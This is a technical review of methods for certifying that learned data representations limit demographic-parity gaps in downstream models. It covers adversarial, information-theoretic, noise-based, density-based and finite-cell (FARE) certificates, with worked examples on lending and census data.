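The proof takes a few lines. Write π for the share of people in group 1, and q₁ and q₀ for the two groups' rates of positive predictions. The average of h(Z) × S is πq₁, because the product is 1 only for members of group 1 with a positive prediction. The average of h(Z) is πq₁ + (1 − π)q₀, and the average of S is π. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

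πq₁ − π[πq₁ + (1 − π)q₀] = π(1 − π)(q₁ − q₀)

Dividing the covariance by the variance of S, π(1 − π), leaves q₁ − q₀. In the two-valued example, the rule that produces the gap has a covariance of 0.18 − 0.46 × 0.30 = 0.042. Dividing by the variance, 0.21, gives 0.20. The rule that always predicts group 0 has a covariance of zero.

The variance of S is the same for every model, so a model that maximizes the absolute covariance also maximizes the gap. Training the adversary to maximize absolute covariance therefore avoids the problem with plain accuracy. Luo and colleagues add that, intuitively, the worst case arises when the adversary optimally predicts S or its opposite. This is true if "optimal" refers to balanced accuracy, but it can be false for plain accuracy, as the two-valued example shows.

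For more than two groups, the method applies the identity to each pair of groups i and j, using only the people in those two groups. The multiplier is one over the variance of the group label within the pair, which equals 2 + πᵢ/πⱼ + πⱼ/πᵢ. It is 4 for groups of equal size and about 28 for the largest group in the Income data (52% of records) paired with one of the smallest (2%). For that pair, a covariance of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of about 0.28.

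### Bounding the gap through mutual information

An older idea is to avoid adversaries and limit the mutual information between Z and S, written I(Z; S). This quantity measures how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about S, and it is zero when the two are independent. Researchers had long used it as a stand-in for the gap. Gupta and colleagues proved a definite relation, which holds for every downstream model:

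I(Z; S) ≥ ψ(gap(h))

Here ψ is an increasing function, so a producer who keeps the information at or below ψ(ε) also keeps every gap at or below ε. For two groups,

ψ(g) = (1 − π) f(πg) + π f((1 − π)g)

where f(V) is the larger of ln((2 + V)/(2 − V)) − 2V/(2 + V) and V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288. For small gaps the term V²/2 dominates, and ψ(g) is close to π(1 − π)g²/2.

The proof starts by writing the information as a weighted average of two divergences, each measuring how far one group's distribution of Z is from the whole population's. A known inequality gives a lower bound on each divergence in terms of V, the sum of the absolute differences between that group's distribution and the population's. The last step replaces the distance between the two groups' distributions with the gap, which cannot be larger than that distance.

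That step is looser than necessary. The sum of the absolute differences is twice the total variation distance, so the gap is at most half the sum. Since the information grows roughly with the square of the distance, the missing factor of two makes the requirement about four times too strict. In the two-valued example, the information is 0.017 (in natural-log units), but the bound allows only 0.0042 for ε = 0.20. Replacing ψ(ε) with ψ(2ε) is equally valid and raises the limit to 0.017, which is almost exactly right for this representation.

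The correction helps less elsewhere, because representations with the same worst-case gap can contain very different amounts of information. Suppose 20% of group 1 and nobody in group 0 receives a value c, while everyone else receives d. The worst-case gap is again 0.20, but the information is 0.077, because c reveals a person's group with certainty. For that amount of information, even the corrected upper bound on the gap is 0.42.

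Luo and colleagues use a chart by Gupta and colleagues to show that the bound is loose. In the chart, a representation of the Adult data had information of about 0.035 and a gap of about 0.15. To guarantee that gap, the bound would require information of about 0.0025, which is fourteen times lower. Luo and colleagues infer that information of 0.035 is low enough to ensure a gap of at most 0.15. But the chart shows the gap of a trained downstream model, and the worst-case gap could be larger. With the factor of two corrected, the bound would require information of about 0.010, and information of 0.035 would guarantee a gap of at most about 0.28. So the bound is loose, but probably by less than a factor of fourteen.

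### A test on the Adult data

A further problem is that the mutual information is too hard to compute for a neural-network encoder, so Luo and colleagues used an upper bound on it that they could estimate from data. That bound also limits how much information Z contains about a person's other features, which is the information that makes a representation useful.

Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) made this their main method in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*. The 2025 paper reports the same test on the Adult data with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, which required the information to stay below about 0.0044. The researchers used from 10% to 100% of the available training data, and the method returned an encoder in every run. Fewer than 10% of the runs exceeded the permitted gap, as intended.

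The income model's average gap, however, was close to zero rather than 0.2, and its predictions were poor as measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. The researchers called the constraint "overly conservative". The low failure rate is also weak evidence for the method, because an ordinary encoder with no fairness constraint stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs once it had 65% or more of the training data.

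Such a small gap limits accuracy because, as in the lender's example, forcing the gap to zero puts a minimum on the sum of the two groups' error rates. Zhao and Gordon show that allowing a gap lowers this minimum by the size of the gap. In their version of the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so the minimum is about 0.20 with no gap and disappears at the permitted gap of 0.2. The method therefore imposed a loss of accuracy that the user's choice of ε did not require.

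In 2023 the researchers tried to recover some of that accuracy by adding slack to the threshold. For ε = 0.08 on the Adult data, they raised the limit on mutual information from the strict value of about 0.0007 to 0.32. Predictions from the resulting representations were about as good as those of competing methods, and the measured gaps stayed within 0.08 in at least 90% of runs. But nobody knows how much slack is safe, and the researchers acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds. By 2025 a trained adversary had replaced the mutual-information method, which had moved to an appendix.

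## Can the largest gap be bounded from a finite sample?

The lender's office can always use a sample of applicants to get a lower bound on the worst-case gap. To get a useful upper bound, it has to restrict the encoder, add noise to the representation, or make assumptions about the applicants or the downstream models.

### Why a lower bound is easy

The worst-case gap is at least as large as any one adversary's gap, so a lower confidence limit for one adversary's gap is also a lower confidence limit for the worst case. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) builds such limits from any classifier by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from the measured gap. The office's model for guessing sex had a gap of 0.14 on 1,000 men and 800 women, with a standard error of 0.023. The office can therefore state with about 90% confidence that the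 worst-case gap is at least 0.11, so the encoder fails if the maximum allowed gap is 0.10.

The matching upper limit is 0.17, but it applies only to that model. Another model could have a gap of 0.60 and the calculation would not show it, so Luo and colleagues have to assume that their adversary is the worst possible model.

Michel and Näf give an example of how easily an adversary can miss a difference. Each record has 12 features. In the first group, these are independent and normally distributed. The second group is the same except that 1% of its members have two features shifted upward by three standard deviations. The total variation distance is just under 0.01. Michel and Näf trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to estimate the probability that a record comes from the second group. They then tested it on 10,000 records from each group at two cuts:

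| Cut | Flagged in first group | Flagged in second group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,879 | 4,850 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75 | 0.0009 |

With groups of equal size, 0.5 would be the best cut if the forest's probabilities were exact. But they are inexact, and a cut at 0.5 divides the ordinary records almost at random, which hides the small difference between the groups. A cut at 0.7 picks out the few unusual records. An office that used only the standard cut of 0.5 would have found no difference. Trying every cut and reporting the best one would invalidate the confidence level, so Michel and Näf offer a second estimator that accounts for the search.

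### Why an upper bound can be impossible

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) prove in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* that for many common encoders, no adversary can reliably find the worst-case gap from a sample, however large the sample is. They call an adversary that learns from a sample an auditor.

Suppose there are K equally common kinds of applicant, and the encoder gives each kind its own value of Z. For each kind, a single coin flip decides whether all its members are men or women. Z then determines sex, so the worst-case gap is 1. An auditor can memorize the sex that goes with each value in its sample, but at any other value it can only guess. The chance that a new applicant has a value missing from a sample of n records is

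(1 − 1/K)ⁿ

On average over the coin flips, the auditor's gap falls short of the true gap by at least this much. With 5,000 records and a million kinds, the shortfall is at least 0.995. A one-to-one encoder, which never gives two different records the same value, puts no limit on K when the features are continuous. So for any sample size, there is a population in which the auditor finds almost none of the gap.

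The result is that for each auditor, there is a population on which it fails. The preprint sometimes describes this as a single population on which all auditors fail. That can't be right, because for any fixed set of coin flips, some auditor happens to guess them all correctly.

A similar argument applies to certificates. The coin-flip population can be compared with one in which every kind is half men and half women, so the worst-case gap is zero. With a billion kinds, the chance that 5,000 records contain the same value twice is about 1.2%. If no value repeats, a sample from either population is a list of 5,000 different values, each with a random sex. A valid procedure at δ = 0.10 must report a bound of 1 in at least 90% of samples from the coin-flip population, so it must also report that bound in more than 88% of samples from the fair population.

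Real applicants with similar records usually have similar chances of being men. But an office that relies on this is making an assumption, and its certificate is valid only if that assumption is true of its applicants.

### Chi-squared information

Gitiaux and Rangwala's condition for estimating the worst-case gap uses the chi-squared information between a person's features X and the representation Z:

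I(X; Z) = average over x and z of ( p(z given x) / p(z) − 1 )²

The ratio compares how likely a value z is for one record with how likely it is in the whole population. If Z does not depend on the record, the ratio is always 1 and the information is zero. The more closely a value of Z identifies the record it came from, the larger the information.

A deterministic encoder always gives the same record the same value. If it has K values, its chi-squared information is K − 1, however common each value is, so the four-value encoder in the earlier example has information of 3. A deterministic encoder's information is therefore finite in every population only if it has finitely many values.

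Ordinary mutual information can't replace chi-squared information. Gitiaux and Rangwala describe an encoder with infinitely many values whose mutual information with the features is only about 2 nats, while its chi-squared information is infinite.

They prove two results:

- **Necessary condition.** For any auditor, there is a population in which its expected shortfall is at least (1 − 1/I)ⁿ. If the information can be infinite, no sample size guarantees a useful estimate. The proof covers only deterministic encoders, and Gitiaux and Rangwala conjecture that the result also holds for randomized ones.
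- **Sufficient condition.** If the information within each group is finite, there is an auditor whose expected error is at most 2(√(I₀/n₀) + √(I₁/n₁)), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. Four times as many records halve this bound. The result covers randomized encoders too.

In the published version, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021) summarize the two results as an "if and only if". The preprint does not prove the "only if" part for randomized encoders.

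### Adding noise

A producer can make the information finite by adding random noise to the encoder's output. The office computes f(x), adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, and releases the result. Each applicant then has a distribution of possible representations instead of a single one. These distributions overlap, so a sample gives information about values of Z that it does not contain.

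If no output of the encoder has a length above R, the expected error in Gitiaux and Rangwala's theorem is at most

2 × exp(R²/(2σ²)) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

The bound depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, R/σ, and not on the number of dimensions. With 2,500 men and 2,500 women, the bound is 0.13 at a ratio of 1 and 7.2 at a ratio of 3, which is useless. Reducing it to 0.13 at a ratio of 3 would require about 15 million records. These figures are rough because the theorem and its proof use different constants, but the bound grows exponentially with either set.

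The bound also limits only the average error over many samples, but a certificate needs a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the office knows only that the error averages at most 0.13, the most it can conclude with 90% confidence is that the error is below 1.3.

A high-probability bound is nevertheless possible for a noisy encoder that was fixed before the test:

1. Put a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ around f(x) for every held-out record, and average the clouds within each group.
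2. Compute the total variation distance T between the two averages by simulation. (Gitiaux and Rangwala use this quantity as a penalty in training.)
3. Add √( (ln(1/δ)/2) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ).

Each group's averaged cloud is an unbiased estimate of that group's true distribution. Sampling error tends to push the two estimates apart, so T is on average at least as large as the true distance, by Jensen's inequality. Replacing one man's record changes T by at most 1/n₁, and replacing one woman's changes it by at most 1/n₀. McDiarmid's inequality, a generalization of Hoeffding's, then limits how far T is likely to fall below its average. For 2,500 people per group and δ = 0.10, the added margin is 0.03 at any noise level. But with very little noise, different applicants' clouds barely overlap, and T is close to 1 even for a fair encoder. The office therefore still needs enough noise to make the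 clouds overlap.

### A certificate that needs no data

With enough noise, the office can bound the largest gap without a sample. Two applicants whose encoder outputs are a distance D apart have Gaussian clouds with the same spread σ, so the best guess at which applicant produced a given z is the one whose center is nearer. This guess is right with probability Φ(D/(2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the total variation distance between the two clouds is 2Φ(D/(2σ)) − 1.

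Two outputs of length at most R are at most 2R apart. Each group's distribution is an average of clouds, and two such averages can't be further apart than the most distant pair of clouds. Therefore

worst-case gap ≤ 2Φ(R/σ) − 1

At R/σ = 0.1 the bound is about 0.08. It holds with certainty for every population and every sensitive attribute, including those the office never recorded. The office only has to shrink any output longer than R before adding the noise. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 8R.

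The drawback is that the bound also limits how well a model can separate applicants who will repay from those who won't, because it applies to every way of dividing the applicants. At a ratio of 0.1, a model that approves 50% of the people who would default can approve at most 58% of those who would repay. By the same argument, any downstream model has an AUC of at most Φ(√2 × R/σ), where an AUC of 0.5 is chance. The last column of the table gives Gitiaux and Rangwala's bound for 2,500 people per group.

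| R/σ | Bound on the gap without data | Highest possible AUC | Bound on the expected error from a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.997 | above 0.999 | 7.2 |

Enough noise to guarantee fairness by itself makes the representation nearly useless. A ratio around 1 allows useful predictions, but the encoder must then learn to hide each person's sex, and the office needs a sample to check that it has.

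The office must also draw the noise only once per applicant. A team that received 100 copies of the same applicants, each with fresh noise, could average the copies and raise the ratio from 0.1 to 1.

### How the noise performed in experiments

Gitiaux and Rangwala compared their method, which adds noise, with two that train an adversary and add no noise. They used two artificial datasets, one a pair of three-dimensional spirals and the other small images in which shape was the sensitive attribute. Without noise, the auditors measured gaps of 0.02 to 0.06, but new neural networks trained on the same representations reached gaps of 0.39 to 0.80. With noise, the auditor measured 0.08 on the spirals and 0.14 on the images, and the new networks reached 0.13 and 0.20.

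Noise made the auditor's figure far more reliable, but the figure was still 0.05 to 0.06 too low. This is understandable because the "empirical certificate" is one auditor's measured gap, which only estimates a lower bound on the largest gap. On the Adult data and a set of health insurance records, the auditor's figure was higher than the gap of every network tested once there was enough noise.

Adding noise made the representations less useful in some tests but not in others. On the spirals, the error in reconstructing the original data rose to 1.19, from 0.09 or less without noise, while on the images it did not change. On the Adult data, the noisy representations predicted income somewhat less accurately than the other methods at small gaps and more accurately at large ones. But that test used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.015. If the encoder's outputs had a length of about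 1, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 67, far too high for the theorem to give a useful bound. The test therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when there is enough noise for a useful guarantee.

### Assuming that the density is known

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) keeps one-to-one encoders and instead assumes that the producer knows how the original features are distributed within each group. It trains two encoders, one per group, so the producer has to know a person's group to encode their record. Each encoder is a normalizing flow, a neural network whose steps can all be reversed. A standard formula then converts the density of the features into the exact density of Z.

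A producer who knows both densities can compute the optimal adversary directly instead of training one. The producer then simulates people from those densities, measures this adversary's gap and adds a Hoeffding margin. A margin of 0.01 at δ = 0.10 requires about 73,000 simulated people per group, which takes only computing time.

When all features are categorical, the fairest pair of one-to-one encoders ranks the profiles in each group by frequency and gives profiles with the same rank the same code. This can pair people with very different outcomes, so Balunović and colleagues also use a version that matches only profiles with the same predicted outcome.

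On the Adult data, the bound on any adversary's accuracy against the flows was 61.1%, which corresponds to a worst-case gap of 0.22. The strongest attack tried against them reached 59.6%, a gap of 0.19. Against three methods based on adversarial training, attacks of a kind not used in training reached 74.5% to 85.2%. Income predictions were 84.4% accurate with the flows and about 86% accurate with the other three methods.

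In these experiments, however, the densities were estimates. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each estimated density is within a total variation distance of ε/2 of the true one, adding ε to the bound makes it valid. An error of 0.05 in each density would raise the bound from 0.22 to 0.32. They concede that this error is often intractable to compute. Without further assumptions, the office can't bound the error from a sample, because such a bound would also give an upper bound on the worst-case gap of a one-to-one encoder. The less accurate the estimated densities are, the less the certificate protects the applicants. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators set rules for density estimation, and note that the harm a poor estimate could do is largely unexplored.

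A weaker assumption is that the density has a known form. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* that if the data in both groups are Gaussian, a fairly simple classifier comes close to the optimal one. Its expected shortfall shrinks faster than one over the square root of the sample size, apart from a logarithmic factor. But a trained encoder's outputs are not guaranteed to be Gaussian.

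### Protecting against fewer models

The office can also choose to cover only some models. An integral probability metric is the largest difference between two groups' averages of v(Z), over all functions v in a chosen family. If the family contains every yes-or-no function, the metric is the total variation distance. The metric is easier to estimate when the family is smaller.

In *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) use a very small family of single artificial neurons, each of which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a number between 0 and 1. They prove that a small metric for these neurons also limits the gap in average scores for much richer models. For certain very smooth models, the gap is at most a constant times the metric. These include some common kernel models, which predict from a person's similarity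 to others. For models that a shallow neural network approximates well, the gap is at most a constant times the cube root of the metric, so a metric of 0.001 guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.1 times the constant.

*ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a different type of neuron and adds a high-probability bound. With n people per group, the measured metric differs from the true one by at most c/√n + t, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−nt²/16). For 2,500 people per group and 90% confidence, t is 0.14. The paper doesn't give a value for c or for the constant that links the metric to the models' gaps, so the office can't calculate a certificate from the theorems as stated.

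The bound depends on the number of dimensions again when the downstream models are less smooth. If β measures smoothness (roughly, the number of derivatives a model has) and Z has d dimensions, the gap is at most a constant times the metric raised to the power 2β/(d + 3), as long as β is below (d + 3)/2. With 50 dimensions and β = 1, a metric of 0.001 guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.77 times the constant.

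A more basic limitation is that both guarantees cover scores, not yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model gives every man a score of 0.51 and every woman 0.49. The average scores differ by only 0.02, but if the lender approves everyone above 0.50, the demographic-parity gap is 1. The theorems exclude such cutoffs because the decision jumps suddenly at the threshold. Balunović and colleagues point out that the optimal adversary generally has such jumps too.

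These methods do reduce measured gaps. In one test on health insurance records, the original data gave a gap of 0.302. Kim and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.138, and the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues reduced it to 0.170.

Other work gives guarantees for narrower families of models. *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models* (Tan et al., 2020) designs representations for kernel models. *FairSSL* (2025) analyzes models whose score is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, and derives a guarantee from the distance between the two groups' average representations and the spread of scores within each group. Neither guarantee would cover a decision tree trained by a lender's team.

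Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that protecting against every use is the wrong goal when the data will serve one known task. The strongest dependence between a person's group and any function of the data is at least as large as the dependence between the group and one model's predictions, so a producer who forces the strongest dependence toward zero may destroy information that the task needs. They instead tailor the data to one task and look for conditions under which other models trained for that task will also be fair. This would suit an office that served only the repayment team, but it would not protect applicants from a later team that predicts something else, or from anyone who deliberately trains a model to guess sex.

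## How is a representation with finitely many values certified?

If an encoder gives every applicant one of a small number of values, each value appears many times in a sample, and the office can count how many men and women receive it. Jovanović and colleagues use this idea in their method, FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders). The encoder sorts applicants into k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation, so a gap can arise only if the mix of men and women differs between cells.

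### From the best guesser to a sum over cells

In each cell, the optimal adversary guesses the group for which that cell is more common. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

BA(h*) = ½ Σ max( p₀(zᵢ), p₁(zᵢ) )

where p₀(zᵢ) and p₁(zᵢ) are the shares of women and of men who fall into cell i. FARE uses Bayes' rule to rewrite this as

BA(h*) = Σ p(zᵢ) × max( qᵢ(0) / (2q(0)), qᵢ(1) / (2q(1)) )

Here p(zᵢ) is the share of all applicants in cell i, qᵢ(0) and qᵢ(1) are the shares of women and men within the cell, and q(0) and q(1) are their shares among all applicants. These are all proportions, so the standard intervals can bound each of them.

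### The certificate, step by step

The office splits its records into training, validation and test sets. It trains the encoder on the training set only, and divides the error probability δ into three parts, δ = δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃.

1. **Overall group shares (training set).** A Clopper-Pearson interval with error probability δ₁ gives a lower limit for each group's share of all applicants. These turn into upper limits for 1/(2q(0)) and 1/(2q(1)).
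2. **Group shares in each cell (validation set).** Clopper-Pearson limits bound the shares of women and men in every cell from above. There are 2k limits, each with error probability δ₂/(2k), so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Multiplying each by its limit from step 1 and taking the larger product gives a number tᵢ for the cell.
3. **The weighted sum (test set).** Each test record receives the tᵢ of its cell. The office averages these numbers and adds a Hoeffding margin with error probability δ₃, which gives an upper limit S on the balanced accuracy. The range in Hoeffding's inequality is only the distance between the smallest and the largest tᵢ.

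The certificate is T = 2S − 1. By the union bound, the chance that at least one step fails is at most δ. Jovanović and colleagues use δ = 0.05, split into 0.04 for the cells and 0.005 for each of the other steps.

Step 1 can reuse the training records because the share of women among all applicants does not depend on the encoder. Step 2 measures the share of women in each cell, which does depend on the encoder. Training selected cells that looked balanced in the training records, so step 2 needs records that were not used to choose them. Step 3 needs another separate set of records because Hoeffding's inequality requires the tᵢ to be fixed before the office looks at the records used in the average.

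The test set is also used to measure the accuracy and gaps of downstream models, which is fine as long as nobody uses the results to choose an encoder. The same caution applies to the paper's charts, because they show the best certificates from many training runs and the 95% confidence applies only to each certificate on its own.

For more than two groups, the office runs the procedure on each pair of groups and divides δ among the pairs. The procedure stays the same for tasks with more than two possible predictions, because the most unfair model uses only two of them. For equal opportunity, which compares the groups only among people with a positive outcome, the office keeps only those people's records. That certificate covers every model but only one outcome, so it does not cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

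### An example with three cells

The counts in this example are invented. The lender has 40,000 training records, half of them for women, and 5,000 records each for validation and testing. It sets δ = 0.10 and splits it into 0.01, 0.08 and 0.01.

In step 1, each group's share of all applicants is at least 49.4%, so both multipliers are at most 1.013. In step 2, there are six limits with an error probability of 0.0133 each:

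| Cell | Men | Women | Larger group's share | Upper limit | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 900 | 55% | 57.5% | 0.582 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 52.5% | 0.532 |
| C | 400 | 600 | 60% | 63.4% | 0.643 |

Suppose 2,000 test records fall into cell A, 2,000 into B and 1,000 into C. The average of t is then 0.574. The Hoeffding margin adds about 0.002, so S is about 0.577 and the certificate is T = 0.153. The office can state with 90% confidence that no model built on these three cells has a gap above 0.153.

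The largest gap in the validation records themselves is 0.08, which occurs when a model approves everyone in cell A and nobody in cell C. Nearly three quarters of the extra 0.073 comes from the limits on the cells, and most of the rest comes from the overall group shares.

### Why more cells loosen the bound

With a fixed number of records, more cells mean fewer records in each and a smaller error probability for each limit. The next table keeps the 5,000 validation records and assumes the best possible outcome, in which the cells are equally large and every one contains exactly as many men as women:

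| Cells | Records per cell | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.48 |

Jovanović and colleagues found the same pattern on real data. They trained encoders with different limits on the number of cells, once with settings that favored fairness and once with settings that favored accuracy:

| Maximum cells | Fair: accuracy | Fair: certificate | Accurate: accuracy | Accurate: measured gap | Accurate: certificate |
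|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

Under the accurate settings, the certificate more than doubled while the measured gap fell. Some of the increase may reflect a real rise in the worst-case gap, which can happen without a rise in the measured gap. Splitting a cell can raise the worst-case gap but never lower it, since a consumer can always treat the two parts alike.

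### A tighter bound from the same counts

FARE's bound is looser than it has to be. Let A* be the set of cells that produces the largest gap in the whole population. The office doesn't know which cells these are, but the population and the encoder determine them before anyone looks at the held-out records. Hoeffding's inequality for separate groups therefore applies to A*, just as it would to one fixed model. The largest measured gap over all sets of cells is at least the measured gap of A*, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

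worst-case gap ≤ largest measured gap + √( (ln(1/δ)/2) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of men and women in the held-out records. This is the bound for noisy encoders from the previous section, without the noise. In the three-cell example, the validation set alone gives 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, compared with FARE's 0.153. If the test records have the same proportions, combining the two sets lowers the bound to 0.101.

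The margins differ because FARE's allows for large chance errors in every cell at once, while in reality errors in different cells partly cancel. The new margin does not depend on the number of cells, but the measured gap tends to grow with it because smaller cells are more unbalanced by chance. With 50 equal cells and 5,000 records, a perfectly fair encoder would have a largest measured gap of about 0.08 on average. The new bound would typically be about 0.11, whereas FARE's is at least 0.33.

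### How the tree builds the cells

The certificate works for any encoder with finitely many values, but the encoder also has to be useful. Jovanović and colleagues tried k-means clustering, which groups similar records without regard to sex. Its measured gaps and certificates were both much worse than those of their main encoder, a decision tree.

The tree starts with all training records in one cell and repeatedly splits a cell in two, for example at an income of $40,000. An ordinary classification tree chooses splits that make the outcome labels in each cell as uniform as possible. It measures this by the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive labels. The impurity is 0 if everyone in the cell has the same label and 0.5 if the labels are evenly divided. FARE's criterion adds a term for the sensitive attribute:

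FairGini = (1 − γ) × Gini(label) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(group))

The tree minimizes the average of this quantity over its cells, weighted by cell size. The user chooses γ between 0 and 1, and a larger value puts more weight on mixing the groups.

In one hypothetical cell, 80% of applicants repay and half are men. In another, 95% repay but 80% are men. Lower scores are better, so at γ = 0.5 the second cell is preferred despite its imbalance, with a score of 0.138 against 0.160 for the first. At γ = 0.85 the first is strongly preferred, with a score of 0.048 against 0.167.

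The size-weighted group term is smallest when every cell has the same share of men as the whole population, because the cells' shares must average out to the overall share. This is exactly when the worst-case gap is zero. So if most applicants are men, minimizing the term does not push every cell toward equal numbers of men and women.

A standard tree splits an attribute such as occupation by separating one category at a time, which uses up cells and loosens the certificate. With 20 occupations there are 524,287 ways to form two groups, so FARE sorts the occupations and considers only the 19 places where it could cut the list. It tries several orderings, some of which account for both the outcome rate and the share of each sex.

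Once the tree is finished, FARE represents each cell by the median of every numerical feature and the most common value of every categorical one. People can read these cells directly. For example, in a six-cell encoder trained on US census data, one cell held all college graduates aged 25 or older who worked in management, business or science. Training FARE on the California census data took 3 seconds on one processor core, while four competing methods took between 19 and 57 minutes with a graphics card.

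### Five requirements for a practical certificate

Jovanović and colleagues set out five requirements and argue that no earlier method of fair representation learning met all of them:

| Requirement | Earlier work that fails it |
|---|---|
| The bound holds with a stated high probability, not just on average | Gitiaux and Rangwala's theorem on noisy encoders |
| It holds for the actual, finite sample | McNamara and colleagues, Madras and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues |
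| It assumes nothing about the distribution of the data | Balunović and colleagues |
| It assumes nothing about the type of downstream model | Kim and colleagues, Tan et al. |
| Its value on real data is computable and below 1 | Most of the above |

The methods in the second row bound the gap by a quantity that nobody can compute, such as the balanced accuracy of the optimal adversary. They then approximate that quantity without bounding the approximation error.

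FARE restricts the encoder to k possible output values. The producer can check that this restriction holds because it chooses the encoder, but it can't check assumptions about the true distribution of applicants or control which models consumers train.

The objection to added noise from Jovanović and colleagues does not rule out the whole approach. They object that the noise theorem depends on the largest output a neural network can produce, which is NP-hard to compute, so no efficient general method is known. A producer can avoid this computation by shortening any output above a chosen length. The high-probability bound for noisy encoders in the previous section also meets the first four requirements, although nobody has yet shown that it gives useful values on real data.

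### How tight are the certificates, and what do they cost?

On the census income data, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. FARE's most accurate encoders came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained on the original features. Doubling the data by adding a second year barely changed this difference, so it probably comes from the encoder rather than a shortage of records. The most accurate encoders also have the loosest certificates, so a user who wants a strong guarantee loses more than 1.5 points of accuracy.

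The loss of accuracy is clearer when consumers use a representation for new tasks. Jovanović and colleagues trained encoders on the Health data, a set of patient records with age as the sensitive attribute, and then predicted five medical conditions that were not used in training. For each condition, they reported the most accurate result with a measured gap of at most 0.20 and the most accurate with a gap of at most 0.05. The last two columns give the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome and of a model trained on the original features, both from Pouget and colleagues' version of the same data.

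| Condition code | Certificate, gap ≤ 0.20 | Accuracy | Certificate, gap ≤ 0.05 | Accuracy | Common outcome | Original features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 0.73 | 79.3% | 0.57 | 78.7% | – | – |
| NEUMENT | 0.72 | 73.2% | 0.43 | 72.1% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.55 | 74.4% | 0.12 | 69.5% | 67.9% | 79.4% |
| METAB3 | 0.48 | 69.8% | 0.12 | 66.1% | 65.1% | 78.4% |
| MSC2A3 | 0.48 | 67.4% | 0.12 | 63.0% | 61.9% | 78.4% |

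For MISCHRT, one model had a gap of at most 0.05, but the certificate ruled out only gaps above 0.57. Although the true worst case might be well below that, a regulator with a limit of 0.20 could not approve the representation on this evidence. The three certificates of 0.12 would pass, but the predictions were only 1.0 to 1.6 points more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome.

A tree trained to predict one label keeps little information irrelevant to that label. When Pouget and colleagues retested FARE and four other methods, all five did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the training label and much worse on unrelated ones. On the Health data, some supposedly fair representations led to larger gaps than the original features. FARE achieved a reasonable trade-off on the unrelated tasks when the tree was trained on their labels directly, so those tasks were not inherently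 too hard.

Pouget and colleagues therefore built a version of FARE that ignores labels and puts similar records in the same cell. It did better on the unrelated tasks and worse on the closely related ones. But it used between 200 and 12,800 cells, and FARE's bound generally can't be computed with more than 200 cells. The simpler bound described earlier could still be computed, but with 12,800 equal cells and 50,000 held-out records, it would be about 0.40 for a perfectly fair encoder, which is below 1 but too loose for most purposes.

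More data would tighten the certificates. FARE's certificates were tighter on the nationwide census data, with 1.4 million training records, than on the California data, with 166,000. To isolate the effect of sample size, Jovanović and colleagues repeated the California dataset 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times and recomputed the certificates, which became much tighter. They warn that these bounds do not hold for the original problem, because copies of a record contain no new information about the population. In the three-cell example, copying every record 32 times would lower the certificate from 0.153 to about 0.093 without justification. The experiment only estimates what the certificates would be if someone collected that many new records and found the same proportions.

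### Other encoders with finitely many values

Several other methods produce discrete representations without certifying them. *Fair Representations by Compression* (2021) encodes each record as a string of bits, and shows that shorter codes make it harder for a trained classifier to guess the sensitive attribute. *SoFaiR* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2022) trains a single encoder whose bits the user can hide to make the representation fairer, or reveal to make it more informative. The paper estimates the representation's fairness with five trained neural networks, which give only a lower bound on how much information about the group remains.

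*Privacy for Fairness* (2024) includes a neural network that assigns each record to the nearest of K learned vectors. If K is small and the network is fixed before the test, FARE's procedure could certify this encoder unchanged. A neural network might form more useful cells than a tree does, particularly for images, but this would need testing. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) uses FARE's way of splitting categories to collect less detailed personal data. Its tree is designed to make personal attributes hard to infer from each cell.

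In *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2025) divide one attribute at a time into ranges with nearly equal group shares. Exactly equal shares are often impossible. On a German credit dataset, about a third of the cases with three ranges had no solution, but allowing a deviation of 3 percentage points made every case solvable. In another test, halving the imbalance of three attributes reduced the measured gap of a loan-risk model from 0.055 to 0.005.

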